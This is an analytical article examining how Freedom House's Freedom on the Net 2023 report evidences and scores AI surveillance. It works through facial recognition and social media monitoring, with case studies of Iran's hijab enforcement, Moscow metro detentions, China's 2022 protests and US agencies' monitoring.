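# AI Surveillance and Facial Recognition in Freedom House's Freedom on the Net 2023

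## What the 2023 report says about AI surveillance and how it measures it

Freedom House, a US nonprofit that promotes democracy and human rights, publishes *Freedom on the Net*, a yearly study of human rights online. Each country receives a score from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free) and a footnoted report that explains the score. The study also includes a main essay on global trends. The 2023 essay was about artificial intelligence (AI) and dealt mostly with censorship and disinformation. More briefly, Freedom House also claimed in it that surveillance systems search social media for dissent and use facial scans to identify protesters.

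The 2023 edition, *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers June 2022 to May 2023 in 70 countries, which are home to 88 percent of the world's internet users. Freedom House released it on 4 October 2023, according to the launch notice, *Freedom on the Net 2023* (2023). More than 85 analysts and advisers contributed. Researchers for 19 countries, including China, Russia and India, asked to remain anonymous. For most countries, an outside researcher or organization drafts the report and proposes scores on 21 questions. Participants in a regional meeting then critique and adjust the draft scores, and Freedom House staff edit and fact-check the reports and review all the scores to keep them comparable across countries. The scores are expert judgments against a checklist, and the process does not involve counting cameras or testing software.

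Ten donors paid for the edition, including Google, Amazon, Verizon, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the US State Department's human rights bureau. Freedom House states that donors have no influence on its research priorities, findings or recommendations. The text gives this claim some support because it criticizes some of the donors. In the main essay, Freedom House staff members Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson (2023) criticize Google and Twitch, which Amazon owns, for cutting teams that worked on elections, AI ethics or content moderation. The report also recommends that Congress rein in surveillance by US agencies. These passages don't show whether donor funding kept other topics out of the report.

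The method has since changed. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the US government funded a substantial part of *Freedom on the Net* for years, until the Trump administration's cuts forced layoffs at Freedom House. For the latest edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), staff wrote the country summaries and consulted independent experts on only some countries. That edition assesses 38 countries, according to VPNLab's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026). The 2023 edition therefore draws on a wider range of outside research than the current one.

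### How the two technologies work

Facial recognition starts with an image, from a street camera, a phone or a photograph posted online. Software finds the face and adjusts for its angle and size. A neural network, a program trained on a very large number of example photographs, then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers, often several hundred. Training adjusts the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people.

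In verification, the software compares the new template with one stored template, as when a phone checks that its owner is holding it. In identification, it compares the new template with every template in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and the software returns the stored faces that score above it as candidates, usually with names attached. Raising the threshold returns fewer strangers who resemble the people the police are looking for, but it also misses more of those people, particularly when the image is dark, blurred or taken from above.

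A facial recognition search returns more wrong candidates as the database grows. If *f* is the chance that two different people's faces score above the match threshold, and the database holds *N* other people, a search returns about *N* × *f* wrong candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that *f* is one in a million. A phone making a single comparison will almost never accept a stranger, but a search of 50 million identity-card photographs at the same threshold will return about 50 wrong people, whether or not it also returns the right one. Real error rates vary with the software, the image and the population. Police can shorten the list by considering only the highest score or by having an officer check each candidate, but if the person in the picture is not in the database, every candidate is wrong.

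Whom a state can find also depends on the database. A set of arrest photographs covers only people who have been arrested, while a national identity-card register covers nearly every adult. To track someone rather than identify them once, the operator repeats the search across many cameras and arranges the matches by time and place.

Social media monitoring begins when an agency or its contractor gathers posts through a platform's data interface, copies them from public pages with a program, buys them from a vendor, or reads closed groups through an account under a false name. Filters keep the posts that contain certain words, places or account names. Machine-learning classifiers may then sort these posts by topic or tone, or give each post or person a risk score, while other software maps who follows, replies to and reposts whom. Somebody still has to connect an account to a real person,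 through a phone number, a photograph or a request to the platform. Finally, an analyst reads the flagged material and decides what to do about it.

An officer can do most of this by hand with a search box, and many do. Automation allows far more posts to be checked, which also means more errors. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless posts will flag 100,000 a day if it scans 10 million of them. Funk and colleagues point to a similar weakness in platforms' moderation software, which flags material too broadly or inconsistently, especially slang and languages other than English. Political speech under a repressive government often uses slang, irony and code words. In the same essay, they describe how people used hashtags such as "A4" to get past the censors during China's protests of November 2022, a reference to the blank sheets of paper that demonstrators held up.

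### Where the edition makes its surveillance claims

The central claim about AI surveillance is one sentence in the essay's first paragraph. It states as current fact that sophisticated systems "rapidly trawl social media for signs of dissent", and that large datasets are combined with facial scans to identify and track prodemocracy protesters. It names no country, agency, product or case. The surrounding sentences on censorship and disinformation are just as general, but those subjects, unlike surveillance, each get a chapter with examples, such as India's rules requiring large platforms to use automated moderation, or a manipulated audio clip that appeared to implicate a Nigerian presidential candidate in vote rigging.

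An infographic two paragraphs further on, about how AI can harm human rights, has six boxes. Four of them concern surveillance, wholly or in part:

- **Privacy.** Big-data systems combine large amounts of personal data and infer people's most sensitive information from it.
- **Free expression.** Besides automated censorship, AI surveillance can lead people to censor themselves for fear of reprisal.
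- **Due process.** Tools such as social media monitoring do without standards like probable cause (the reasonable grounds that US police need for an arrest or a search) and treat everyone as a possible wrongdoer.
- **Association and assembly.** Facial recognition can identify and track prodemocracy protesters, so that state forces can arrest them or retaliate.

The other two boxes are about access to information and discrimination. Freedom House uses the word "can" in the boxes for both self-censorship and facial recognition, and it is much easier to support a claim about what a technology can do than the essay's claim about what is happening. The claims in the boxes also need different kinds of evidence. Showing that police identified a protester by face requires a case with some reason to think that the name came from software rather than an informer or a phone record. Showing self-censorship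 requires knowing what people would otherwise have written. The due process claim is partly a legal argument that a system that scans everybody's posts to find a few searches most people without suspicion, however accurate it is.

The third of the five recommendations near the end of the edition deals with disproportionate government surveillance, including biometric tools and social media monitoring, and the fourth deals with personal data. The chapter on regulation also mentions facial recognition among the technologies that the European Union's draft AI Act would cover.

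The essay's most concrete account of a state finding dissidents through social media involves no AI. In Myanmar, the army and its informants shared information about opponents in Telegram groups, and the authorities then identified, detained and in some cases forcibly disappeared them. *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom's Decline* (2023), a companion article published the day after the report, lists this among the Myanmar military's crudest tactics, as a form of repression that had little to do with AI. The essay's paragraph on Iran covers internet shutdowns, blocked platforms and two executions, but does not mention facial recognition.

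That companion article also states that the report "explores two ways that AI is undermining internet freedom", censorship and disinformation. TIME summarized the report in the same way. The essay's glossary follows this division too. It explains chatbots, bots, deepfakes and synthetic media, but has no entry for facial recognition. It defines computer vision models as models that generate images, such as Midjourney and DALL-E, although computer vision usually means software that interprets images, including facial recognition. The essay takes its vocabulary from generative AI, which was major news in 2023.

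### Counts for censorship and disinformation, none for surveillance

The essay gives figures for its two main subjects. In at least 22 countries, the law required social media companies to use automated systems to moderate content, either outright or by setting deadlines too short for human reviewers. (The key findings in the web version give 21, while the essay's body and the booklet give 22.) In at least 16 countries, someone used generative AI to distort information on political or social issues. The essay gives no equivalent figure for AI surveillance, such as the number of countries where police use facial recognition to find protesters or where social media monitoring is automated. Freedom House offers the country data behind the essay and its graphics in a separate spreadsheet, so this gap concerns the published essay, which is the part most readers and reporters use.

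The figure of 22 counts legal duties, which a researcher can establish by reading statutes, but it does not measure how much lawful speech the software removed. The figure of 16 counts countries with observed incidents, and Funk and colleagues call it a likely undercount because fact-checkers have trouble proving that a clip came from AI. Surveillance is harder to count by either method. A deepfake has to circulate in public to work, while a face search inside a police database leaves no public trace unless an official boasts of it, a document leaks or a case reaches court. A contract for cameras proves that they were bought, but not that they were used. Funk and colleagues do not explain why they gave no number for surveillance, but this difficulty would be a good reason. It also means that the missing count is no sign that AI surveillance is rare. Without a count, a reader of the essay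 cannot tell whether its opening sentence describes a few countries or dozens.

Another table in the edition comes close to measuring AI surveillance. Freedom House tracks nine "Key Internet Controls" in every country, and one of them records whether the state passed a new law or directive that increased surveillance or restricted anonymity. Because this control covers only new laws and directives, it would not include a police force that links its cameras to an identity register under an old law or without any law.

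### What the score can and cannot register

The essay has no count, and the country scores carry little of this information. The 21 questions fall into three groups, worth 25 points for obstacles to access, 35 for limits on content and 40 for violations of user rights. State surveillance belongs to the third group, where indicator C5 covers whether state surveillance of internet activities infringes on people's right to privacy. Countries receive 0 to 6 points on C5, and more points mean more freedom.

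C5 has ten subquestions. They cover legal protections and whether officials obey them, blanket collection of communications data, oversight, monitoring of public posts, the capacity to intercept private messages, surveillance by local police, AI, manual searches of people's devices, and whether surveillance disproportionately affects dissidents or minorities. The eighth is whether state actors use AI and other advanced technology for online surveillance without appropriate oversight. Social media monitoring fits this subquestion well, and it also fits the one on public posts, whether or not it uses AI. Street and metro station cameras fit only partly, because what they watch is not internet activity. A researcher could include them under the subquestion on local police, or where the police match camera images against photographs from social media.

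The subquestions carry no points of their own. They are reminders of what to consider before choosing one number for the whole indicator. If all ten did count equally, AI would account for 0.6 of a country's 100 points. In practice the scores are whole numbers, so a change in AI surveillance alone will either move C5 by a point or leave no mark. The actual changes of 2023, which Freedom House lists in its press release, *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Are Amplifying a Crisis for Human Rights Online* (2023), give a sense of scale:

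| Change | Effect on the 100-point score |
|---|---|
| C5 falls by one step | −1 |
| C5, self-censorship (B4) and companies' handling of user data (C6) each fall by one step | −3 |
| Actual fall in Belarus, Costa Rica and Nicaragua, 2023 | −3 |
| Actual fall in Iran, the year's largest | −5 |
| C5 falls from full marks to zero | −6 |

The second row matters because surveillance can also affect the score through other indicators. Researchers consider fear of state surveillance under the indicator on self-censorship, and legal rights over biometric data under C6. A government that built a large AI surveillance system could therefore lose several points, but readers could not identify the cause from the score, since a data-retention law or widespread spyware might produce the same loss. The indicator on penalties concerns online activities, so its wording does not cover the arrest of someone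 whom a camera identified at a march and who had posted nothing.

C5 scores also have a floor of 0, so a country already there cannot lose another point, however many cameras it installs. Governments with the most developed surveillance are the most likely to score at or near that floor. China's total score in 2023 was 9. The three status labels are coarser than the scores: Free covers 70 to 100, Partly Free 40 to 69 and Not Free 0 to 39. Hungary scored 69, so one more point on C5 could have made it Free. For most of the 70 countries, a one-point change would have altered the total but not the label.

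In the same press release, Freedom House states that innovations in AI contributed to the thirteenth consecutive year of decline in global internet freedom. That may well be true, but the scores don't isolate the effect of AI surveillance, because researchers weigh it with other factors under the same questions. The evidence has to come from the country reports, where the authors describe particular systems, arrests and laws and footnote their sources.

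## Iran: facial recognition and enforcement of the hijab law

Iranian law has required women to cover their hair in public since 1979. In September 2022, Jina Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old Kurdish woman, died in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her for wearing her hijab improperly. Protests under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" spread across the country and lasted for months. In the main essay of the 2023 edition, Freedom House mentions increased surveillance during the protests, but the claim that the state used facial recognition against unveiled women appears in the Iran country report, under indicator C5.

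### The claim and its one footnote

According to Freedom House's country report *Iran*, reports emerged during the protests that the authorities were "using AI-powered technology, including facial recognition, to identify and target protesters", particularly women who broke the hijab law. The footnote cites only one article, Wired's *Iran Says Face Recognition Will ID Women Breaking Hijab Laws* (January 2023).

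The Wired article is more cautious than the Freedom House sentence that cites it. It draws heavily on Shaparak Shajarizadeh, who fled to Canada in 2018 after three arrests for defying the hijab law. She and others noticed that police were arresting people at home a day or two after an alleged offense, and they feared this meant facial recognition was already in use. Wired adds that police could have identified the women in other ways. It states as fact that Iranian traffic officials began using facial recognition in 2020 to issue fines and to text women about the hijab, and that some of Iran's facial recognition comes from Tiandy, a Chinese camera company. Freedom House therefore had grounds to write that reports had emerged, but the claim about protesters and unveiled women is based on suspicion rather than a documented case.

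C5 also states that several investigations found that the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, had bought facial recognition from Tiandy. The footnote cites the same Wired article, which refers to one investigation, a December 2021 report by IPVM, a company that tracks the surveillance industry. IPVM found that Tiandy's Iranian website had once listed the IRGC, the police and a prison labor organization as customers.

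The sourcing is also partly circular, because Wired interviewed Cathryn Grothe, a research analyst at Freedom House. She said that people organizing online in Iran suspected the authorities had recognized them and then targeted them offline. She added that, if the government's claims were true, this would be the first case she knew of a state using the technology to enforce a dress law aimed at women. VOA and Gizmodo then repeated Wired's story, so the three press reports from January 2023 amount to one source. VOA's *Iran may be using facial recognition technology to police hijab law* (2023) says Wired reported that Iran is "likely" using the technology, which is a stronger claim than Wired made. Gizmodo credited Shajarizadeh's quotation to "Sarzamineh", which is part of the name of an amusement park in the original article.

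### Surveillance and the five-point fall

Iran scored 11 out of 100 in 2023: 6 of 25 for obstacles to access, 4 of 35 for limits on content and 1 of 40 for violations of user rights. The total was the lowest in the Middle East, according to Freedom House's regional press release, *Internet Freedom in the Middle East Remained Restricted in 2023* (2023). Iran's score fell by five points because five indicators each dropped from 1 to 0.

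| Indicator | Freedom House's reason for taking the last point |
|---|---|
| A3, control over connectivity | Authorities cut or disrupted connections during the protests |
| B5, manipulation of online content | Progovernment "cyberbattalions" discredited activists and drew attention away from the crackdown |
| C3, penalties for online activity | More arrests over protest-related posts, and several executions partly over online content |
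| C5, state surveillance | Reports that authorities intercept data, access encrypted communications and track phones |
| C7, intimidation and violence | Harassment, killings and torture to silence internet users |

State surveillance (C5) accounts for one of the five points. Freedom House's explanation for that change concerns phones and intercepted data, so by its account facial recognition contributed to none of the five.

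Iran's score for self-censorship stayed at 1 out of 4. Freedom House describes an unprecedented level of critical speech during the protests, and many women posted pictures of themselves without the hijab. Many people spoke out knowing that the state was watching, although surveillance may have silenced others.

### What officials announced and what women reported

About two weeks before Amini's death, Mohammad-Saleh Hashemi-Golpayegani, head of the state body that promotes virtue and prevents vice, said in an interview that cameras in public places would detect "failure to observe hijab laws". He said the authorities could check faces against the national identity database to issue fines and make arrests. According to Wired, that database dates from 2015 and includes face scans. Mousa Ghazanfarabadi, who headed parliament's legal and judicial committee, argued that cameras would reduce the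 police presence and end clashes with citizens. In March 2023 another member of parliament, Bijan Nobaveh, spoke of "smart" enforcement and of cutting off phone and internet service to women who ignored warnings.

These men influenced the policy, so their statements are good evidence of what the state wanted. But the statements mostly describe plans, and officials had reasons to exaggerate. A woman who believes that any camera can identify her may cover her hair even if it can't. *Surveillance and Secrecy*, a 2023 study by Kazemi and Mohajerin for the monitoring site Filterwatch, examines the official claims and suggests another motive: after Amini's death, the government wanted to appear to be giving up violent enforcement.

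Women's accounts are evidence that police could identify people after the event. Mahsa Alimardani, who researches freedom of expression in Iran at the University of Oxford, told Wired that she had heard of women receiving hijab citations in the mail without having met any officer. Demonstrators described agents who came to their homes knowing where they had been and when they had used their phones to film, according to The Intercept's *Hacked Documents* (2022). Many of these accounts reached the press second-hand, through researchers and activists abroad. This is hard to avoid because Iran imprisons people for such conversations, but it leaves reporters with little to check. A mailed citation proves that police had a woman's name and address, but she has no way of knowing how they got them.

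Kazemi and Mohajerin concluded that it was unclear what type of facial recognition the authorities used, how much they used it and where it came from, and that they still relied on less advanced methods. Police had been texting car owners about the hijab since 2019, under a program called the "Monitoring Plan", and some men with long hair reportedly received the same warnings. Matching these drivers' faces to identity records would have shown that they were men. The reports also weaken Wired's statement that traffic officials used facial recognition for such messages, since a picture of long hair and a number plate would have been enough.

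Kazemi and Mohajerin add that during the protests, security forces seem to have posted pictures and videos on progovernment channels so that followers could help identify the people in them. A state would have little need for this if it could search its identity database quickly and reliably, but it might still do it if the search were slow or often wrong.

### Finding a woman without recognizing her face

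The easiest way to enforce the hijab law is through cars. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, quotes a text message that addressed a driver for Snapp, a ride-hailing service, as the owner of a car with a certain license plate. The message gave the place and time of the offense, Imam Square at 10:02 a.m. on 30 May 2023, and threatened to impound the car for 15 days if it happened again. The unveiled woman may well have been a passenger, and the authorities could threaten the driver without learning who she was.

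Members of the public can use Nazer, a phone app, to report a car with an unveiled woman in it. The user gives the number plate, place and time, and the registered owner receives a warning. *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of Surveillance and Interception on Citizens* (2025), a study by Holistic Resilience's Privacy Rights and Surveillance Monitoring project (PRISM), lists Nazer alongside municipal cameras, biometric identity cards, the mobile phone registry, and court and bank databases.

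Some of the best-known cases required no detection. Security forces arrested the actress Taraneh Alidoosti in December 2022 after she posted a photograph of herself without a hijab on Instagram. That month, an amusement park near Tehran closed after a picture of a woman working there without a hijab spread online. The woman's workplace was already public knowledge, and closing a business also pressures other owners to police their staff and customers.

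Freedom House's country report describes several more methods. Security agencies used location data from a food-delivery app to arrest a photographer in October 2022. The Committee to Protect Journalists documented 48 cases in which the authorities seized and searched detained journalists' devices. The authorities recovered deleted files with Disk Drill, a consumer program. A seized phone can expose its owner's contacts, including people no camera has recorded. A report quoted by the trade publication Biometric Update says that identifying citizens in public "does not necessarily require complex facial recognition systems".

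### SIAM and the phone network

The most detailed evidence concerns mobile phones. In 2022 a person who claimed to have hacked Ariantel, an Iranian mobile carrier, gave The Intercept years of its emails and documents. Among them were two manuals for SIAM, a program with roughly 40 functions through which Iran's telecommunications regulator can query and control customers' phone service. The Intercept shared material with researchers at the University of Toronto, whose analysis, Citizen Lab's *You Move, They Follow* (2023), sets out the commands. An official who wanted to know who had attended a demonstration could proceed like this:

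1. *LocationCustomerList* returns the phone numbers connected to a given cell tower. It also returns each phone's IMEI, an identifying number that stays the same when the owner changes the SIM card.
2. *FullSearchByNum* turns a number into a person, with a home address, passport details, family information and billing history. Buyers must show identification to get a SIM card in Iran, and a central database called Shahkar stores information on all mobile subscribers.
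3. *GetCdr* lists that person's calls and texts, with the other party's number, the time and the location. *GetIPDR* provides similar records for internet sessions. From these an analyst can work out whom the person knows.
4. *Force2GNumber* pushes the phone onto the old 2G network, where calls and texts are easy to intercept and most apps stop working. *ApplySuspIp* disconnects it from the internet altogether.

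Citizen Lab found no provision for legal warrants in the design. These steps are database queries and network commands, and none of them requires AI. C5 says SIAM can access encrypted communications, but this needs some qualification. Forcing a phone onto 2G exposes ordinary calls and texts because 2G encryption is weak or absent. It does not decrypt messages in an app with its own encryption, though it may make the app unusable.

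How far Iran uses SIAM is less certain than the country report implies. Police in Isfahan sent people texts confirming that they had been at a scene of "unrest", which a tower search would make possible, but The Intercept acknowledges that the documents do not mention SIAM being used against protesters. Citizen Lab writes that it is not clear how much of the planned system Iran has put into practice, and it found no final contracts with the foreign suppliers that were negotiating with Ariantel. However, the regulator complained in one email about frequent interruptions in Ariantel's service, so at least this carrier was probably connected. Freedom House leaves out Citizen Lab's caution and reports that government agencies have been using SIAM to intercept, store and analyze mobile data. The point that Iran lost on C5 is therefore based partly on evidence of what the system was designed to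 do.

SIAM cannot detect hijab violations by itself. Phone records don't show what anyone is wearing, and one tower can serve a large crowd, so a person or a camera still has to see the woman. But combining phone data with camera footage could make mediocre facial recognition much more useful. For example, if a search of the identity register returns 50 women who resemble someone in a station, and only one of them had a phone connected to the nearest tower at that minute, police have a likely name. This example is hypothetical, but Holistic Resilience describes software that cross-references phone metadata with personal records so that the authorities can impose penalties without confronting anyone.

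### Does the facial recognition work?

In its December 2025 study, Holistic Resilience concludes that "full fledged" facial recognition remains technically out of reach for Iran. In many cases the authorities collect images, sound and location data but have not yet connected them to working automated analysis. The algorithms have particular trouble determining whether a woman is veiled and identifying people in a protest. Agencies therefore combine human-operated cameras, apps for field agents and the national databases. PRISM's shorter article, *Iran’s Hybrid Surveillance Model* (2025), traces threatening texts received in Isfahan, Rasht and Tehran to phone tracking, identity cards and public transport data, and treats the facial recognition in state-linked headlines as less important.

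Other evidence suggests that Iran does use the technology. According to Biometric Update, a March 2025 report by the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the country uses facial recognition against women who refuse to wear the hijab. In December 2023, a journalist at *Khorasan*, an outlet with close ties to the government, posted a photograph of a control screen in the Mashhad metro and wrote that it displayed passengers' faces with their age and gender, according to the investigative network Forbidden Stories. The network also reported that Mashhad's live facial recognition software cost 3 billion rials. Biometric Update also describes a contract under which a company called BPO, possibly a front, licensed real-time facial recognition software to the Iranian authorities for almost 9 billion rials. It says the Russian company NtechLab developed the software.

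The Mashhad photograph is limited evidence of facial recognition, because software can estimate a passenger's age and gender from her face without identifying her or using an identity database. The contract is better evidence because it covers recognition itself, but it documents a sale and contains little about results. The UN finding concerns the use of the software, which may still fail often.

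Much of the conflict arises because the sources mean different things by facial recognition. Holistic Resilience describes a system that could spot unveiled women on any street and identify them automatically. Using a licensed product in one city's metro is easier, since passengers walk past fixed cameras at close range under steady light. Both accounts can be true, but "technically out of reach" is too strong if it includes local systems. Most plausibly, Iran has working facial recognition in some places but relies more on number plates, phone records and informants to enforce the law. None of these sources establishes how many hijab penalties, if any, began with a face match.

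### The law and its enforcement after 2023

The state's interest in such technology predates the protests. In 2019 the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which sets cultural policy, adopted a resolution that emphasized using modern technology and statistical monitoring to enforce the dress code. The resolution also moved authority over the policy from the culture ministry to the interior ministry.

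In the summer of 2023, after the edition's coverage period, lawmakers took up a Hijab and Chastity Bill. Its penalties included fines, prison, travel limits, restricted access to bank accounts and bans on online activity. According to Holistic Resilience, the bill also requires public and private bodies to give the authorities real-time access to camera footage, location data and personal identifiers. Parliament passed the bill in September 2023, but the Supreme National Security Council put it on hold in December 2024, before it took effect.

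Enforcement did not depend on the new law. The warning texts to drivers began years before it, and the Stimson Center describes fines and closures for shops, restaurants, malls and pharmacies that serve unveiled women. It also reports that, after the war with Israel in June 2025, women were going without the hijab in unprecedented numbers. Such defiance would be harder to sustain if the government could easily use cameras to identify and fine every woman who took part. But it is only weak evidence that the technology is limited, because the government might be able to identify millions of offenders and still judge it too dangerous to punish them all.

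Protests began in Tehran in late December 2025 and quickly spread nationwide, and security forces used rifles and shotguns against largely peaceful crowds, according to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Iran 2025*. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Iran* (2026) also records mass arbitrary arrests. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian cybersecurity researcher, believes the authorities used FindFace, NtechLab's facial recognition software, during the crackdown, although The Markaz Review notes that this is impossible to verify on the ground. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran describes its observations on the crackdown as preliminary in a 2026 paper covering investigations up to 18 February of that year.

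## Russia, China and the United States: identifying protesters and monitoring social media

Freedom House's evidence for facial recognition in Iran was mostly reports and suspicion. But the main essay makes claims about governments in general, so evidence from other countries could support them. Russia, China and the United States are good places to look because all three have large surveillance systems and long country reports. The C5 sections of those reports contain very different kinds of evidence.

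| Country | C5 score in 2023 (of 6) | Facial recognition used on protesters | Social media monitoring | Detentions linked to these tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1 | Yes, in the Moscow metro | Yes, partly with AI | 67 on one day, all through facial recognition |
| China | 0 | Cameras and phone data, but no mention of facial recognition | Access to private chats | Arrests of protesters, with no number |
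| United States | 2 | Not mentioned | Yes, mostly without mention of AI | None |

### Moscow's cameras and the Russia Day detentions

On the Russia Day holiday in June 2022, Moscow police detained 67 people whom the metro's facial recognition system had identified. Freedom House reports the figure under C5 and describes 43 of the 67 as protesters. The footnote cites a Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL) story from the next day and an August 2022 BBC Russian article about the algorithms used by the city government. This is the most direct country evidence for the essay's claim about facial scans. Unlike the Iran report, the Russia report gives a place, a date and a number of detentions.

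A metro system can find people this way by comparing every passenger's face with a watchlist, a stored set of faces of people the police are looking for. With *P* passengers a day, *W* faces on the list and the same false-match chance *f* as in a single search, the system will produce about *P* × *W* × *f* false alarms a day. If a metro carried 5 million passengers a day and had a list of 1,000 people, an *f* of one in a million would give police about 5,000 false alarms a day, far more than they could check. An *f* of one in a billion would give them about five. An operator therefore needs a strict threshold or a short list.

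Police had detained Yekaterina Maksimova, a journalist and activist, five times in a year because of the metro cameras, according to The Star's *The cyber gulag* (2023). Officers would tell her that the cameras had "reacted" to her, but they often seemed not to know why, and released her after a few hours. False matches are unlikely to explain this, since they would rarely pick out the same activist five times. More likely, someone had put her on a list, and the officers on duty detained whoever set off an alarm. Her account is stronger than those of the Iranian women who received citations by mail, because the police told her that the cameras had identified her.

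Freedom House does not say whether the 43 protesters had demonstrated that day or in the past. If they were on a watchlist because of earlier protests, the police were using facial recognition to keep known activists off the streets during a holiday rather than to identify strangers in a crowd. The essay's phrase "identify and track" could cover both uses, but finding known activists is technically much easier because police already have good photographs of them and need to search for only a limited number of people.

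From September 2022, the Moscow authorities also used the same cameras to find men avoiding mobilization for the war in Ukraine. Freedom House counts at least seven arrests, citing an October 2022 Human Rights Watch article.

The size of the network outside Moscow is harder to establish. Freedom House cites 178,000 cameras with facial recognition in Moscow in 2020, with plans for another 9,000. For the rest of the country, it cites an interior ministry figure of just over 5,000 in July 2021. Two years later, The Moscow Times (2023) reported more than half a million across Russia, 40 percent of them in Moscow. That puts about 200,000 in the capital, which fits the earlier figures, but about 300,000 in the rest of the country, 60 times the ministry's number. Some of the increase was real growth, since 24 of the country's 56 recognition systems were registered after 2022. But the two counts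 probably also differ in what they include, because a camera good enough for facial recognition is not necessarily connected to software that performs it.

Human Rights Watch (2024) wrote that facial recognition had spread in Russia since 2017 without regulation or oversight, and that the authorities had used it to target critics and peaceful protesters, including opponents of the war. According to Biometric Update's *Researchers spotlight Russia's opaque facial recognition surveillance system*, the government plans a national platform to store and process surveillance video. However, the expansion may be underfunded, and the transport ministry has postponed plans for more surveillance at transport hubs. Police in smaller Russian cities may therefore lack the capabilities of police in Moscow.

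### How Russian officials search social media

The Russia report also supports the claim that governments search social media for dissent. Roskomnadzor, Russia's media and telecommunications regulator, monitored Telegram chats and Instagram pages, especially those of people who supported the opposition leader Aleksei Navalny. Its staff identified people behind critical accounts, targeted protest organizers and wrote reports on the public reaction to events such as the invasion of Ukraine. Freedom House's source is a *New York Times* investigation of files leaked from Roskomnadzor's regional office in Bashkortostan.

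A second leak, which RFE/RL investigated, came from the Main Radio Frequency Center, a body under Roskomnadzor. The center shared a chatroom called "Protest Moods" with employees of other agencies and used people's posts to estimate how likely protests were. It also used bot farms to try to get into closed groups. These files are better evidence than the Iranian officials' announcements because staff wrote them for their work, not to impress the public.

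Much of this work could be done by hand, and Freedom House mentions AI only in connection with Oculus, a monitoring system on which the center spent 57 million rubles in August 2022. Oculus lets employees find "prohibited information" in posts, including those with images or video, which matches the essay's description of systems that "rapidly trawl" social media. However, C5 does not link any arrest to Oculus. Russian courts punished many people for posts about the war during the same period, but a prosecutor can learn about a post from an informer or a colleague as easily as from software.

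In the following edition, Freedom House's *Russia* reports that agencies go to "extensive lengths" to surveil the government's online critics. By 2026 the state was also promoting its own messaging app, Max, which stays available during internet outages when most foreign services do not. Freedom House considers Max full of surveillance features, according to *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (Hendrix, 2026). An agency with access to a messaging app's data has less need to infiltrate groups or guess who runs an account.

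### China after the "white paper" protests

In November 2022, a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi killed 10 people during a COVID-19 lockdown, and protests spread to other cities. Freedom House's *China* reports that the authorities then used the country's surveillance system to identify and arrest protesters, "including by using mobile phone data and surveillance cameras". Its footnote cites one *Wall Street Journal* article, dated 29 November 2022.

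The sentence about these arrests does not mention facial recognition or AI. Police can use cameras without either, since an officer can watch the recording and follow someone to a metro station or an apartment block. Phone data may have been enough to identify protesters. People who buy SIM cards in China must register them in their own names and, since December 2019, have their faces scanned. Police can therefore turn a list of the phones near a protest into a list of names, much as in Iran's SIAM system. The article appeared in the same month as the protests, so it can't show how police found the people they arrested in the following weeks.

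ChinaFile, an online magazine, examined more than 76,000 local government documents and found that a third of Chinese counties had bought surveillance equipment in 2019 alone. The purchases included cameras with facial recognition, databases and devices that monitor Wi-Fi traffic, so the share of counties that bought facial recognition that year may be lower. Like camera contracts elsewhere, the documents are evidence of purchases, not of how police used the equipment in November 2022.

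Freedom House's best evidence that Chinese software led to detentions comes from Xinjiang, where the Urumqi fire occurred. Human Rights Watch analyzed a leaked list of 2,000 people from Aksu Prefecture flagged by the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police data system. Most had done nothing violent. Some owned several phones or used Skype, and others had studied the Quran as long ago as the mid-1980s. But the list dates from late 2018 and concerns the mass detention of Muslims, not protests.

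Another case in the China report involved a protest and falls within the coverage period. In June 2022, people organized to demand that banks in Henan province release their frozen deposits. Before a planned protest, their COVID-19 health codes turned red, which restricted their movements. Officials needed only a list of depositors or organizers to do this, not camera footage of the protesters.

The evidence on social media monitoring is also indirect. Users of WeChat, the main Chinese messaging app, have reportedly been punished for conversations they presumably thought were private, and Freedom House infers from this that the authorities have free access to messages on the app. The inference is reasonable for some cases, but in others a member of the chat could have reported the conversation. A *New York Times* investigation of police contract bids is more specific. It found that police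 wanted devices that could collect the social media handles on nearby phones, which would help them connect an account to a person at a protest.

The China report supports the claim that police used surveillance technology to identify protesters. It does not establish that they used facial recognition, although they very likely had it. China was still among the worst countries in the 2026 edition, in which Freedom House also warned about age checks on websites. According to Hendrix and Jahangir, Freedom House cites China and Turkey as countries where identification requirements could create a record of people's online activities.

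### US agencies and social media

Freedom House's *United States* gives the country 2 out of 6 on C5, only one point more than Russia. Most of the section is about intelligence law and access to phones and communications, but it includes several examples of social media monitoring:

- **Tracking protests.** The US Marshals Service used Dataminr, a social media monitoring company, to follow protests about abortion from May to July 2022, around the time of the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision. Freedom House cites emails that The Intercept obtained.
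- **Profiles of protesters.** The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) compiled profiles of people active in protests in Portland, Oregon, with their social media activity, relatives, friends and travel history. Senator Ron Wyden disclosed this in October 2022 and noted that they posed "no threat to homeland security".
- **Fake accounts.** Local police used false profiles to enter people's networks. Documents released by the Brennan Center for Justice in September 2023 point to routine use by the border agency and by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).
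- **Screening travelers.** Since 2019, visa applicants, about 15 million a year, have had to provide their social media user names. In August 2023, 404 Media reported that the border agency had bought software from a company that claims to recognize emotions, for use on travelers' accounts.

These examples show that US agencies searched social media for information about protests and protesters. In Freedom House's account, only the emotion-recognition product clearly involves AI, and the agency bought it to screen travelers. Freedom House doesn't link any arrest to these tools under indicator C5. Under a different indicator, it reports that police briefly detained online journalists at the *Dobbs* protests, but it doesn't connect those detentions to Dataminr. The Portland profiles were a consequence in themselves, because the government kept files on people it had no reason to fear, but they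 were much less serious than the arrests in Moscow.

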